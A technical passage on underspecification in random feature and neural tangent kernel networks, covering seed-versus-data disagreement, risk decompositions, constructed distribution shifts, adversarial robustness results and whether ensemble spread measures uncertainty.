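How wide a network must be before its seed stops mattering depends on the amount of data. With n = 10d instead of 3d, the same calculation gives S/R ≈ 1.92 at N = 2n and 1.45 at N = 10n. The ratio drops to 1 at about N = 25n, compared with about 6n for the smaller data set. More data reduce both the risk and the disagreement, but the kernel risk falls faster, to about 0.0016, so most of what remains is error that the two seeds do not share. (With label noise the kernel risk would be higher and the ratio lower.)

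The corollary also shows where the two networks differ. In the factor ω + I, ω comes from the nonlinear remainders and I from the linear coefficients. In the example with n = 3d, ω is 0.363 and I is 0.145, so about 71% of S comes from the remainders and 29% from differences in the linear coefficients. These shares are the same at every width above n.

### What remains in the kernel limit

The same corollary gives the other two kinds of disagreement. For the example with n = 3d, the values are:

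| N/n | New seed, same data | New data, same weights | New seed and new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.197 | 0.303 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| kernel limit | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Changing the seed alone produces 96% of the disagreement from changing everything when N = 2n, and 18% when N = 100n. Lee and colleagues point out that the training sample alone determines the model when the network is infinitely overparameterised, so shared-sample disagreement vanishes but the other two kinds do not.

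In the kernel limit, a test that changes only the seed would find no disagreement, but another sample of n examples from the same population would give a different function. The mean squared difference between the two functions is 0.014, about half the risk. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't show that the data were sufficient to determine the function, because the kernel and the minimum-norm rule determine whatever the data do not, as in the two-weight model.

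### Where the peak comes from

In the first row of the table, changing only the seed gives 0.290 and changing only the data gives 0.197. These add up to 0.487, but changing both gives only 0.303, so some of the variation must be included in both of the first two numbers.

The variance of an output can come entirely from the interaction between the seed and the data. For example, suppose the output is the product of two coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, one determined by the seed and the other by the data. The output has variance 1, but averaging over either coin gives 0 whatever the result of the other. Neither coin therefore accounts for any of the variance by itself, even though flipping either one again can change the output.

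Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, divide the variance of random feature networks into one part for each source of randomness and one for each combination of sources. The sources are the hidden weights (set by the seed), the training inputs and the label noise. They prove that only one such division treats all the sources alike and has parts that add up consistently. Without label noise, S is twice the sum of the seed's own part and its interaction with the inputs. Shared-weight disagreement is twice the sum of the inputs' own part and the same interaction, so the interaction appears in both columns of the table.

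Solving for the separate parts in the example gives:

| N/n | Bias | Inputs alone | Seed alone | Seed and inputs together | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.109 | 1.339 | 1.477 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.092 | 0.173 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 0.029 |

Close to N = n, the interaction between seed and inputs makes up nine tenths of the risk. Adlam and Pennington prove that this interaction and the three-way interaction of seed, inputs and label noise both become infinite at N = n, while every other part of the risk stays finite. The peak therefore occurs even without label noise, though noise makes it worse. The part due to the seed alone rises only to about 0.12 in this example.

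Their decomposition also explains the infinite bias in Mei and Montanari's analysis, which counts the variation due to the seed and the inputs as bias. When that variation is separated out, the remaining bias is finite at N = n and never increases with width.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, reached a different-sounding conclusion in the same year: that the peak comes from the noise and the initialisation. They remove the sources of randomness one after another. Averaging over the label noise removes the noise variance, then averaging over W removes the initialisation variance, and finally averaging over the training inputs removes the sampling variance and leaves the bias. With a vanishing penalty, the first two variances become infinite at N = n and decrease for wider networks. The sampling variance and the bias have a kink at N = n and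 stay constant after it.

These results are consistent with each other. D'Ascoli and colleagues average over W before the inputs, which removes the interaction between seed and inputs, so it counts as initialisation variance. The reverse order would count it as sampling variance, and the sampling of the data would seem to cause the peak. Adlam and Pennington show that both orders are mathematically valid and lead to opposite explanations.

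The order in d'Ascoli and colleagues is the natural one for underspecification, because a practitioner usually has a single training set but can draw as many seeds as they like. With the data fixed, the interaction appears entirely as disagreement between seeds, and without label noise the initialisation variance is exactly S/2. d'Ascoli and colleagues find that this variance decreases in inverse proportion to the width, which agrees with the factor 1/(N/n − 1). They derived their formulas with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but simulations at d = 200 agreed closely with them.

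d'Ascoli and colleagues also explain why the peak needs no label noise. The nonlinear remainders of the neurons act like noise in the features, and the large output weights at N = n make them cancel at the training points but not at new inputs. This cancellation depends on the particular combination of W and training inputs, so changing either one gives a very different function. The effect fades as the network gets wider.

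Label noise goes through the same process, but part of its effect survives in the kernel limit. In the example with n = 3d, noise of variance σ² adds

σ²(0.32 + 1/(N/n − 1))

to the risk. The second term is half of what the noise adds to S, so it disappears as N/n grows. The first term is the damage that noisy labels do to every seed equally, and making the network wider does not reduce it.

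## How can a small shift harm one model and spare its equals?

The risk R does not depend on the direction of the error in a network's learned coefficients, but a distribution shift can increase the effect of errors in a particular direction. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* uses this to construct a shift that roughly triples the risk of one random feature network and barely affects another that was equally accurate before the shift.

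### Moving every input by the same vector

The shift adds a fixed vector x₀ to every test input, and the correct label is still β times the new input. The vector x₀ has length Δ, which stays fixed as d grows, while the inputs have length √d. With Δ = 2 and d = 10,000, for example, an input of length 100 moves by 2. If x₀ is spread evenly over the coordinates, each changes by 0.02, compared with a standard deviation of 1.

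Inside the network, the input to neuron j changes from w_j·x to w_j·x + w_j·x₀. Since w_j has length 1, the extra term is typically of size Δ/√d, so a linear approximation is accurate:

σ(w_j·x + w_j·x₀) ≈ σ(w_j·x) + σ′(w_j·x)(w_j·x₀).

The slope σ′ of a rectifier is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, so on average it is ½. This is the rectifier's value of μ₁, and integration by parts shows that the average slope equals μ₁ for other activation functions too. The slopes vary from input to input, but over thousands of neurons these variations nearly cancel. Multiplying by the output weights and adding up gives

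f(x + x₀) ≈ f(x) + (μ₁Wᵀθ)·x₀.

The shift therefore moves every prediction by the same amount. It also moves every correct label by β·x₀, so the error at each input changes by a constant, the difference between the two. The errors average to zero on the training distribution, so the cross term disappears when we square and average:

R_shifted ≈ R + [(β − μ₁Wᵀθ)·x₀]².

(The appendix leaves out the square in its equation 37 and restores it in equation 41.)

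A shift in a random direction barely changes the risk. The running example uses the rectifier, a noise-free target with ‖β‖ = 1, n = 3d and N = 2n, and the squared length of its coefficient error is 0.069. With Δ = 2 and d = 10,000, a random shift raises the risk by about 0.00003, from 0.17. A shift raises the risk substantially only if x₀ points in a direction where the network's coefficients are wrong.

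### Choosing the direction

The learned coefficients μ₁Wᵀθ have a part along β and a part perpendicular to it. The part along β is what the network has learned about the target, shrunk to 0.855β in the example. The perpendicular part is spurious because it responds to input directions that don't affect the label. D'Amour and colleagues take one network, with known weights W₀, and choose x₀ to point along its spurious part.

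The part of the shift along β is removed because it would hide the difference between seeds. Every network shrinks β by the same factor, whatever its seed, so a shift along β raises every network's risk by the same 0.021Δ². With that part removed, the shift leaves the correct labels unchanged, so any change in the predictions is an error.

How much does this hurt another network, trained on the same data with a new seed? Its spurious part has two components. One is the average over all seeds, which depends only on the training data and is common to all the networks. The other is specific to the seed. In many dimensions, the seed-specific components of two networks are nearly at right angles to each other and to the common component. If A is the squared length of the common component and B that of the seed-specific one, the shift raises the risk of the two networks by

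Δ²(A + B) for the targeted network, and Δ²A²/(A + B) for the other.

Both numbers come from the risk decomposition in the previous section. A, the part due to the training inputs alone, is about 0.0068. B, the linear coefficients' share of S/2, is about 0.041/(N/n − 1).

At N = 2n, a shift with Δ = 2 moves all the targeted network's predictions by 0.44 and raises its risk from 0.173 to 0.365. The same shift moves the other network's predictions by only 0.06 and raises its risk to 0.176.

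### The simulation

D'Amour and colleagues test the construction on networks with rectifier neurons, d = 80 and a noise-free linear target, averaging over 50 realisations. The targeted network's risk rises about threefold, while an independent network's risk rises very little.

The paper does not state the value of Δ, but the formula puts a lower limit on it. The squared length of the coefficient error is at most R, so the shift can multiply the risk by at most 1 + Δ². Tripling the risk therefore requires Δ ≥ √2. The inputs have length √80 ≈ 8.9, so the shift must be at least 16% as long as an input. In the example with n = 3d and N = 2n, a shift of Δ ≈ 2.7, or 30% of the input length, triples one network's risk and raises the other's by 4%.

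So the shift in the simulation was not tiny, but the same Δ would be under 3% of the input length at d = 10,000. A shift that small can still affect the output because the network adds up many small contributions. A spurious part of length 0.22 spread over 10,000 coordinates gives each one a coefficient of about 0.002. That is too small to matter by itself, but x₀ pushes every coordinate in the direction that makes the contributions add.

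D'Amour and colleagues do not determine which shift is most harmful. Within the linear approximation, it is the one that points along the whole coefficient error, including the shortfall along β. At N = 2n, that shift would raise the targeted network's risk by 0.069Δ², compared with 0.048Δ² for the shift they use.

### From one seed's failure to everyone's

As N/n grows, B vanishes and A stays the same. For Δ = 2 and n = 3d, the two formulas give:

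| N/n | Risk before the shift | Rise for the targeted network | Rise for a network with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 0.32 | 113% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 111% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.064 | 107% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.044 | 104% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.029 | 98% | 87% |
| kernel limit | 0.028 | 97% | 97% |

In relative terms, widening the networks barely reduces the harm to the targeted one and increases the harm to the others, until a shift built against one seed harms them all equally. In absolute terms, wider networks do better, with the rise for the targeted network falling from 0.36 at N = 1.5n to 0.027 in the kernel limit.

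Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, demonstrate the shared kind of failure with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. For an infinitely wide network, they derive a formula for the harmful change to an image that uses only the architecture and the training data. An attacker can therefore compute the change before anyone trains the network, and it cannot depend on what is peculiar to one seed. They then trained wide two-layer networks to tell cars from planes, using small learning rates to keep the networks close to their kernel approximation. Changes computed from the kernel reduced the networks' accuracy about as much as changes computed from their actual weights, eventually to 0%.

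In the noise-free example, the random feature model's shared failure comes from accidents of the training sample. Retraining with a new seed does not remove it, but networks trained on a fresh sample would hardly respond to the old x₀. More data also shrinks the failure, with A falling from 0.0068 at n = 3d to 0.00015 at n = 10d. Someone who compares only seeds could see every network fail in the same way, mistake the failure for a structural one, and wrongly conclude that the best predictor for the training distribution must fail too.

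Label noise increases the shared part, A. In the kernel limit, it adds 0.32σ² to every network's risk, all of it in A. With σ² = 0.5, A rises from 0.007 to 0.17, and the risk against the noise-free target rises to 0.19. Nearly all of the error then lies in spurious coefficients that all seeds share.

### Can enough neurons make the model robust?

*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) proves that adding parameters cannot make random feature models robust when they are trained on noisy labels. The paper measures fragility by multiplying the length of an input by the length of the model's gradient at that input. This product estimates how far the output can move when an adversary changes the input by a fixed fraction of its length. A model counts as robust if the product stays bounded as the problem grows. For a random feature model with N parameters,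 trained on n examples of dimension d, the product grows at least as fast as n^(1/6), however large N is, provided that N is much larger than n and d, and n is smaller than about d^(3/2).

The proof first shows that fitting the noise already makes the gradient large. It then shows that the strength of the interaction between a test input's features and those of the training inputs is proportional to μ₁². The fragility therefore depends on the linear part of the activation function, which also produces the spurious coefficients in D'Amour and colleagues' analysis. As Bombari and colleagues added neurons in simulations, fragility kept falling with σ(u) = u², for which μ₁ = 0, but levelled off with σ = tanh. Setting μ₁ = 0 would not solve the problem in this report, however, because the learned coefficients μ₁Wᵀθ would then be zero and the network could not learn a linear target.

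They also consider a two-layer network in the neural tangent regime, where training adjusts only the hidden weights. If the activation function is even (σ(−u) = σ(u)) and the network's initial output is zero, the network becomes robust once it has somewhat more than nd weights. This is close to the best possible result, because an earlier bound by Bubeck and Sellke shows that any model needs about that many to fit noisy data smoothly. But such a network gives the same output at x and −x, so it cannot learn β·x either. The theorem shows that the network can fit its training labels smoothly, but not that it can predict new ones well.

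A stronger adversary can choose a different perturbation for every input. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analyze random feature networks in the proportional limit when the adversary can move each test input by up to ε. They defend the networks with adversarial training, which minimises the error on the worst perturbations of the training examples. With n = 3d and no label noise, for ε up to 0.5, the risk under attack was lowest at a finite width N greater than n and rose as the network widened further. For ε of 1 or more, the trained network did worse at every width than a predictor that always outputs 0.

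That last comparison is weaker evidence of a flaw than it seems, because the adversary changes x but the label stays the same, so the test penalises any response to the change, including a correct one. Even the true function β·x, with ‖β‖ = 1 and no noise, would have a risk of ε² under attack, which at ε = 1 equals the risk of always predicting 0. D'Amour and colleagues' shift is at right angles to β, so it leaves β·x unchanged and penalises only wrong responses.

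In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked ordinarily trained random feature classifiers on pictures of clothing, Japanese characters and digits. Accuracy under attack consistently improved as the number of features grew, except in classifiers trained with squared error on features that approximate the Laplacian kernel. This does not contradict Hassani and Javanmard, whose networks were trained adversarially on a regression task. The formula Δ²(A + B) would also suggest the improvement, since adding neurons reduces B. The experiments did not test whether classifiers with many features fail on different images from one another, and the improvement does not imply that they do.

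### Do natural shifts act this way?

D'Amour and colleagues construct x₀ from the targeted network's weights and the true coefficients β, but natural shifts are not chosen this way. Under the linear approximation, a shift in a random direction would have to be about 1.7 times as long as the inputs to do as much damage as the constructed shift at N = 2n, and the approximation fails for shifts that large. The calculation therefore proves that equally accurate networks can respond very differently to the same small shift, but it provides little information about how often they will.

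A single vector that harms a model on nearly all inputs has some precedent. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one faint pattern that would change a deep network's answer on most photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change the network's answer on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest change that does, then trims the pattern back to the permitted size. The patterns changed no pixel by more than 10, in images whose largest pixel value is about 250. On 50,000 images the algorithm had not used, they changed the answers of six well-known networks 78% to 94% of the time.

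The patterns partly carried over between networks, with a pattern computed for one network changing between 39% and 74% of another's answers. In the random feature model, such partial transfer happens at intermediate widths, where networks share some but not all of their spurious coefficients. The analogy is loose, though, because the six networks differed in architecture as well as in seed. They also had many harmful directions, whereas in the linear approximation a random feature network under a small shift has only one, that of its coefficient error. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recomputed the pattern for one network with the images in a different order, they got nearly perpendicular patterns that were all effective.

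An adversary chooses these patterns too. A natural shift could do similar damage if it happened to follow a direction that the network relies on by mistake, and this is more likely with real data than in the random feature model. The model's inputs vary equally in all directions, so no direction is especially easy to get wrong. Real inputs may hardly vary along some directions during training, so the data barely constrain the coefficients for those directions, as with the input (1, −1) in the two-weight example. A new camera or a new hospital may change the inputs along one of these directions. D'Amour and colleagues' evidence that this happens in practice comes from their experiments on deep networks, not from the random feature model.

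Natural shifts can also follow a correlation in the training data. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) split each input into a core feature, which determines the label, and a spurious feature that tends to accompany it, such as a boat and the blue background behind it. They replace the core feature with an unrelated one, as if putting a truck in front of the blue background, and measure how far the prediction still follows the original label. Linear regression without a penalty learns no such dependence on average, because the core feature explains the label completely. A ridge penalty introduces the dependence because it favors smaller weights, which the model can get by spreading weight over the two correlated features. If both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, then with unlimited data and a penalty of 0.1 the core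 feature gets a weight of 0.885 instead of 1, and the background gets 0.052 instead of 0.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution risk lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases reliance on the background. They also prove that an overparameterised random feature model makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the raw inputs, with an effective penalty that depends on the width. Earlier rigorous results showed only that the two had the same errors, which would not determine how their predictions change with the background. A very wide network therefore relies on the background whatever its seed, because its activation function creates a built-in penalty. This reliance would reappear with a fresh training sample, unlike the accidental coefficients in the isotropic model, because the correlation that causes it is present in the population.

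## What changes in the neural tangent regime?

In the neural tangent regime, a network trains all its weights but still behaves like a linear model, so most of the earlier analysis applies. The main difference for underspecification is that training normally starts from a random function instead of from zero, and traces of that function remain at the end. Networks trained from different seeds can therefore make different predictions even in the kernel limit, where random feature models make the same predictions regardless of seed.

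### A network as a random feature model

Let F(x; w) be the output of a network with weights w, and let w₀ be its random initial weights. Near w₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

F(x; w) ≈ F(x; w₀) + ∇F(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

Each entry of the gradient ∇F(x; w₀) is the rate at which the output at x changes with one weight. Once the seed has determined w₀, these entries depend only on x, so they are random features of x. The displacement θ = w − w₀ acts as the output weights. The appendix to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* uses this as its first example of a random feature model. It assumes a symmetric initialisation, which makes the untrained network output zero, so the term F(x; w₀) disappears.

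For a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x),

the derivative with respect to the output weight a_j is σ(w_j·x)/√N. Up to a constant, this is the feature that the random feature model uses. The derivatives with respect to the d entries of w_j are a_jσ′(w_j·x)x/√N, which adds d more features per neuron. The linearised network therefore has N(d + 1) features, of which the random feature model keeps N.

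The inner product of two gradients is the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ_j σ(w_j·x)σ(w_j·x′) + (x·x′)(1/N) Σ_j a_j²σ′(w_j·x)σ′(w_j·x′).

The first part comes from training the output weights and the second from training the hidden weights. Since θ starts at zero, gradient descent finds the smallest displacement that fits the training data, just as it found the minimum-norm interpolant before.

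### When does the approximation hold?

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as a network's hidden layers become infinitely wide while the data stay the same, the kernel at the start of training converges to a limit that does not depend on the seed, and then stays constant during training. The network can still learn, even though the input to any single hidden neuron hardly changes, because many tiny weight changes add up. If N weights each move by about 1/√N, and the output changes with each at a rate of about 1/√N, the total change in the output is about 1.

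Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, for squared loss and a small enough learning rate, the gap between a network and its linearisation is at most of order 1/√N throughout training. They also measured the kernel in networks trained on 128 images of handwritten digits. Its change during training shrank roughly like 1/N, but the difference between the initial kernel and its infinite-width limit shrank only like 1/√N. So as networks get wider, the change in features during training shrinks faster than the differences in features between seeds. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025), a study of networks that physicists use to describe the inside of the proton, also found that the kernel varied less between seeds at larger widths, in an ensemble of 100 networks.

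Lee, Xiao and colleagues found that the linearisation error grows with the size of the training set, so a network needs to be wider when there is more data.

The underlying cause of this near-linear training is the scale of the model's output rather than its width. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that almost any model trains this way if its output is multiplied by a large enough constant and starts near zero. A model with one weight, f = α(w² − 1), shows the effect. If it starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and trains until the output is 1, it ends at w = √(1 + 1/α). With α = 1, the weight moves to 1.41 and the slope of f with respect to w rises by 41%. With α = 100, the weight moves only to 1.005 and the slope rises by 0.5%, so f is almost exactly linear in w throughout training.

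Their criterion for squared loss is that

‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

should be much smaller than 1, where f₀ is the initial output and Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. In the example this is 1/(2α). For a sum over N neurons with random signs, the factor 1/√N in front makes the criterion hold as N grows. A factor of 1/N does not, and leads to a different infinite-width limit in which the features keep changing.

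### The trained predictor

Suppose the approximation holds exactly. As in any linear model trained from zero, the final displacement is a weighted sum of the training feature vectors, θ = Σ_i b_i∇F(x_i; w₀). The change in the output at any x is then K(x, X)b, where X stands for the n training inputs and K(x, X) is the row of their similarities to x. To fit the labels y, this change must equal y − f₀(X) at the training inputs. Solving for b gives

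f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

The network corrects the errors of its initial function at the training inputs and extends the corrections to other inputs according to their similarity. Rearranging separates the labels from the seed:

f(x) = K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹f₀(X)].

At infinite width, K and the first term are the same for every seed, so all the disagreement between seeds comes from the bracketed term. That term is zero at the training inputs. At an input with no similarity to any of them, it equals the initial output f₀(x), which training leaves unchanged. This happened in the two-weight model, which started from (1, −1) and output 2 at the input (1, −1) both before and after training.

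The bracket doesn't contain the labels y, so label noise doesn't increase disagreement between infinitely wide networks, although it does between random feature models of finite N/n.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues tested the formula on 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons each, trained on 128 examples. On inputs between two training points, both the average output and the spread between seeds followed the prediction throughout training.

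Setting the initial output to zero removes the bracket. One way to do this is to subtract f₀ from the network's output before, during and after training. Another is to start two copies of the network with identical weights and train their difference, divided by √2. This difference starts at zero and has the same tangent kernel as a single copy. D'Amour and colleagues assume a symmetric initialisation, so the features are the only remaining source of disagreement, and that source disappears in the kernel limit.

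### One training example

The size of the bracket is easiest to see with a single training input x₁, when we train only the last layer. K then consists of its first part alone. If the output weights start as independent random numbers with variance 1, this is also the covariance of the initial function in the infinite-width limit. Suppose that f₀ has variance 1 at both x₁ and a test input x, and that the two inputs have similarity c. The formula becomes

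f(x) = cy + f₀(x) − c·f₀(x₁).

The variance over seeds is 1 + c² − 2c² = 1 − c². It is 0.19 at c = 0.9 and 1 at c = 0, as large as before training. The expected squared difference between two seeds' outputs is twice the variance, which is 0.38 at c = 0.9 and 2 at c = 0. At the training input itself, c is 1 and every seed gives y.

With more examples, the variance over seeds depends on how much of the test input's feature vector lies outside the span of the training feature vectors. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this for linear models whose weights start with variance α². The variance over seeds is α² times the squared length of the part of the test input orthogonal to every training input. In an experiment with 60 weights, 20 training examples and 256 models per ensemble, the measured variance differed from this formula's value by a median of 1.9%.

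A penalty of strength β that pulls the weights back towards w₀ replaces K(X, X) with K(X, X) + βI. In the one-example case, β = 0.1 leaves a seed variance of about 0.008 at the training input, because the network no longer fits the label exactly. Earlier work had assumed that wide networks remain close to linear under such a penalty, and Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025) prove it in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*. They also propose a shifted network that replaces the random initial function with any function the user chooses, so that a single training run gives a result free of this randomness.

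### Does the spread measure uncertainty?

Practitioners often train several networks with different seeds and use their disagreement as a measure of the prediction's uncertainty. Bayesian inference makes this idea precise by conditioning a probability distribution over functions, the prior, on the data to obtain the posterior. In the one-example case, if the prior is the distribution of f₀, the posterior at x has mean cy and variance 1 − c². The trained networks' outputs at x have the same mean and variance across seeds, so each seed gives one sample from the posterior.

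The match no longer holds when we train all the layers. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace this to a difference between two kernels. The initial function has covariance C, which comes from the last layer, but training uses the full kernel K, which also includes the earlier layers' contribution. Unless one kernel is a multiple of the other, the trained networks are not samples from the posterior of any such model.

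"Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel" adds to each network a random function that training cannot change. This function supplies the missing variance, so the network starts with covariance K and ends as a sample from the corresponding posterior. The paper also proves that, at infinite width, the predictions of these modified ensembles vary at least as much as those of ordinary ensembles, which in turn vary at least as much as those of ensembles that train only the last layer.

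For the rectifier network with training input (1, 1) and standard Gaussian initial weights, C is 1 at each of the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) and 1/π between them, while K is 2 at each and also 1/π between them. Training only the last layer gives a seed variance of 0.90 at (1, −1), training all layers gives 0.92, and the modified ensemble gives 1.95. Compared with ordinary training of all layers, the modification more than doubles the reported uncertainty at this input without changing the average prediction.

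He et al. tested whether the extra caution helps by training ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and evaluating them on digits mixed with pictures of letters. They counted every answer on a letter as wrong. Among predictions made with at least 60% confidence, the modified ensembles had over 15% less error than the alternatives, but they had about 0.2% more error on the digits alone. When the researchers trained on colour photographs and used house numbers as the unfamiliar images, they found no clear difference.

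Young objects to reading disagreement as uncertainty at all. Doubling the scale α of the initial weights doubles the standard deviation between linear models without changing the information in the data. If the true weights come from a prior with variance τ², the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the posterior variance, so it is correct only when α equals τ. In a more extreme case, the zero-output initialisation removes the disagreement without making the data any more informative. The modification by He and colleagues ties the spread to a definite prior, but someone still has to choose that prior. They found that its scale was important in their classification experiments and tuned it.

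The exact Bayesian match also depends on squared loss. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) notes that for general losses the distribution of infinitely wide ensembles has no tractable form, and approximates it with a Gaussian. Even when C equals K, this approximation has less variance than the standard Gaussian approximation to the posterior.

Other recent work looks for ways to obtain the spread with less computation. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyze a method that trains one network to imitate another, untrained network on the training inputs. At infinite width, half the expected squared error of the imitation equals the variance of an ensemble. The method needs no labels, which makes sense because the bracket contains none. In *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical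 Neural Tangent Kernel*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) linearize a trained network and build an ensemble from the linear version. This ensemble approximates a posterior based on that network's own kernel.

### The choice of kernel

With the initial output set to zero, every infinitely wide network of a given design returns the same predictor, but changing the design changes the predictor. Jacot and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks, the limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. Freezing some of the layers also changes the kernel.

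The single training example, input (1, 1) with label 2, shows how much these choices matter. All the networks below are infinitely wide, have no bias terms, start with zero output and fit the example exactly. The initial weights have variance 1 unless the table gives another value.

| Network | Trained weights | Output at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rectifier, one hidden layer | output only | 0.64 |
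| Rectifier, one hidden layer | hidden only | 0 |
| Rectifier, one hidden layer | all | 0.32 |
| Rectifier, one hidden layer, output weights with variance 4 | all | 0.13 |
| Rectifier, two hidden layers | all | 0.46 |
| tanh, one hidden layer | all | 0 |

The third row follows from the kernel values above, because multiplying the label 2 by (1/π)/2 gives 1/π. The first four networks also give the same output as each other on every multiple of (1, 1), so we cannot distinguish them using held-out data of that kind, as in the two-weight example.

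Retraining with new seeds would not reveal this kind of multiplicity, because the third design gives 0.32 every time. But if the designer picked the activation function for convenience, the choice between kernels is no less arbitrary than the choice of seed.

The kernel also determines how a network extrapolates. *Latent-MoE* (2026), a paper about networks that solve differential equations, shows that the kernel of a wide rectifier network grows with the square of the input's magnitude and changes when all inputs shift by the same amount. Two pairs of inputs can therefore have very different similarities even if the distance within each pair is the same, depending on how far each pair is from the origin.

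### Disagreement in high dimensions

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, analyze the trained predictor for one hidden layer in the proportional limit. Their formula makes it possible to measure the effect of the initial function in the running example, with a rectifier (shifted to have mean zero), n = 3d and a noise-free linear target with ‖β‖ = 1. If N/n then goes to infinity, only the initial function distinguishes the seeds, and S is twice the risk that it adds:

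| Initial variance of the output weights | Risk with zero initial output | Risk added by the initial function | S | S/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.028 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.130 | 0.26 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.093 | 0.533 | 1.07 | 1.70 |

The first row is the random feature model, in which different seeds give the same predictions in this limit. With a variance of 1, the ratio S/R is 1.31, even though the network's width far exceeds the number of training examples. The nonlinear part of f₀ accounts for 0.091 of the 0.130 in added risk, and training cannot cancel it on new inputs because at these sizes the network learns only linear functions of the input.

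The rest consists of spurious linear coefficients that differ between seeds. The shift constructed for the random feature model can therefore still raise one network's risk much more than another's in the kernel limit. With an initial variance of 1 and Δ = 2, the same calculation as before shows that the targeted network's risk, initially 0.20, rises by 0.21, while the risk of a network with another seed rises by only 0.014.

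At finite N/n the kernel itself also differs between seeds, but only one of its two parts varies enough to matter. The part from the hidden weights has Nd features, a number proportional to n², so its random off-diagonal errors are of order 1/n. Errors this small don't affect an n × n matrix, so this part is effectively the same for every seed. It is a multiple of the ordinary inner product x·x′ plus a constant on the diagonal. The part from the output weights has only N features. It is the random feature kernel again, and its small eigenvalues still depend on the seed.

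The constant on the diagonal acts like a ridge penalty. For the rectifier it is a quarter of the initial variance of the output weights. With a variance of 1, no eigenvalue of the kernel matrix can fall below 0.25, whereas those of the random feature kernel come close to zero at N = n. Training the hidden weights therefore reduces disagreement in the directions where random feature models with different seeds disagree most. Adlam and Pennington find the corresponding effect on the risk, though they do not compute S. The spike in risk at N = n shrinks to a small hump, and it grows back as the initial variance of the output weights goes to zero.

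The full network also has an earlier peak, where its total number of weights, N(d + 1), is close to n. The risk can therefore fall, rise and fall again after the network is large enough to fit its training data. Adlam and Pennington saw both the peak and the later hump in rectifier networks trained by gradient descent with n = 6,000 and d = 750. The risk of those networks differed noticeably from the kernel prediction at moderate widths, but the difference shrank as the networks became wider. It arose because the kernel can change during training when N is not much larger than n.

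## Do wider models, or averages of many, hold up better under shift?

Widening a random feature network or averaging many networks removes the differences between seeds and, in the calculations below, reduces the error on shifted data. The remaining error is that of the kernel predictor, which every seed shares, and a shift can make it several times larger.

### Which shifts are harder?

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, by Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, studies shifts that change how much the inputs vary in each direction. Training and test inputs are both Gaussian with mean zero, but their covariance matrices differ. The correct label is the same linear function of the input in both cases, with coefficients β that point in a random direction.

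For each principal direction of the training inputs, let v be the variance during training and v* the variance during testing. One shift is harder than another if its total test variance is at least as large and the ratio of its v* to the other's v* never rises as v increases. A harder shift puts relatively more of the test variance into directions that varied little during training.

Ordinary linear regression shows why this matters. With more examples than dimensions and no penalty, its expected error is

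σ²·d/(n − d − 1) · (average of v*/v over all directions),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Suppose half the directions have variance 1.8 in training and the other half 0.2, and the shift swaps them. The total variance stays the same, but the average of v*/v goes from 1 to about 4.6, and so does the error in relative terms. The training data say little about the coefficients in the low-variance directions, and the shifted inputs vary mostly in those directions.

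Another weakness of random feature networks is the built-in penalty from their activation function, which shrinks poorly determined coefficients the most. For the rectifier with n = 3d and noise-free labels, the paper's formulas imply that the average network underestimates each coefficient by 8% in the high-variance directions and by 45% in the low-variance ones.

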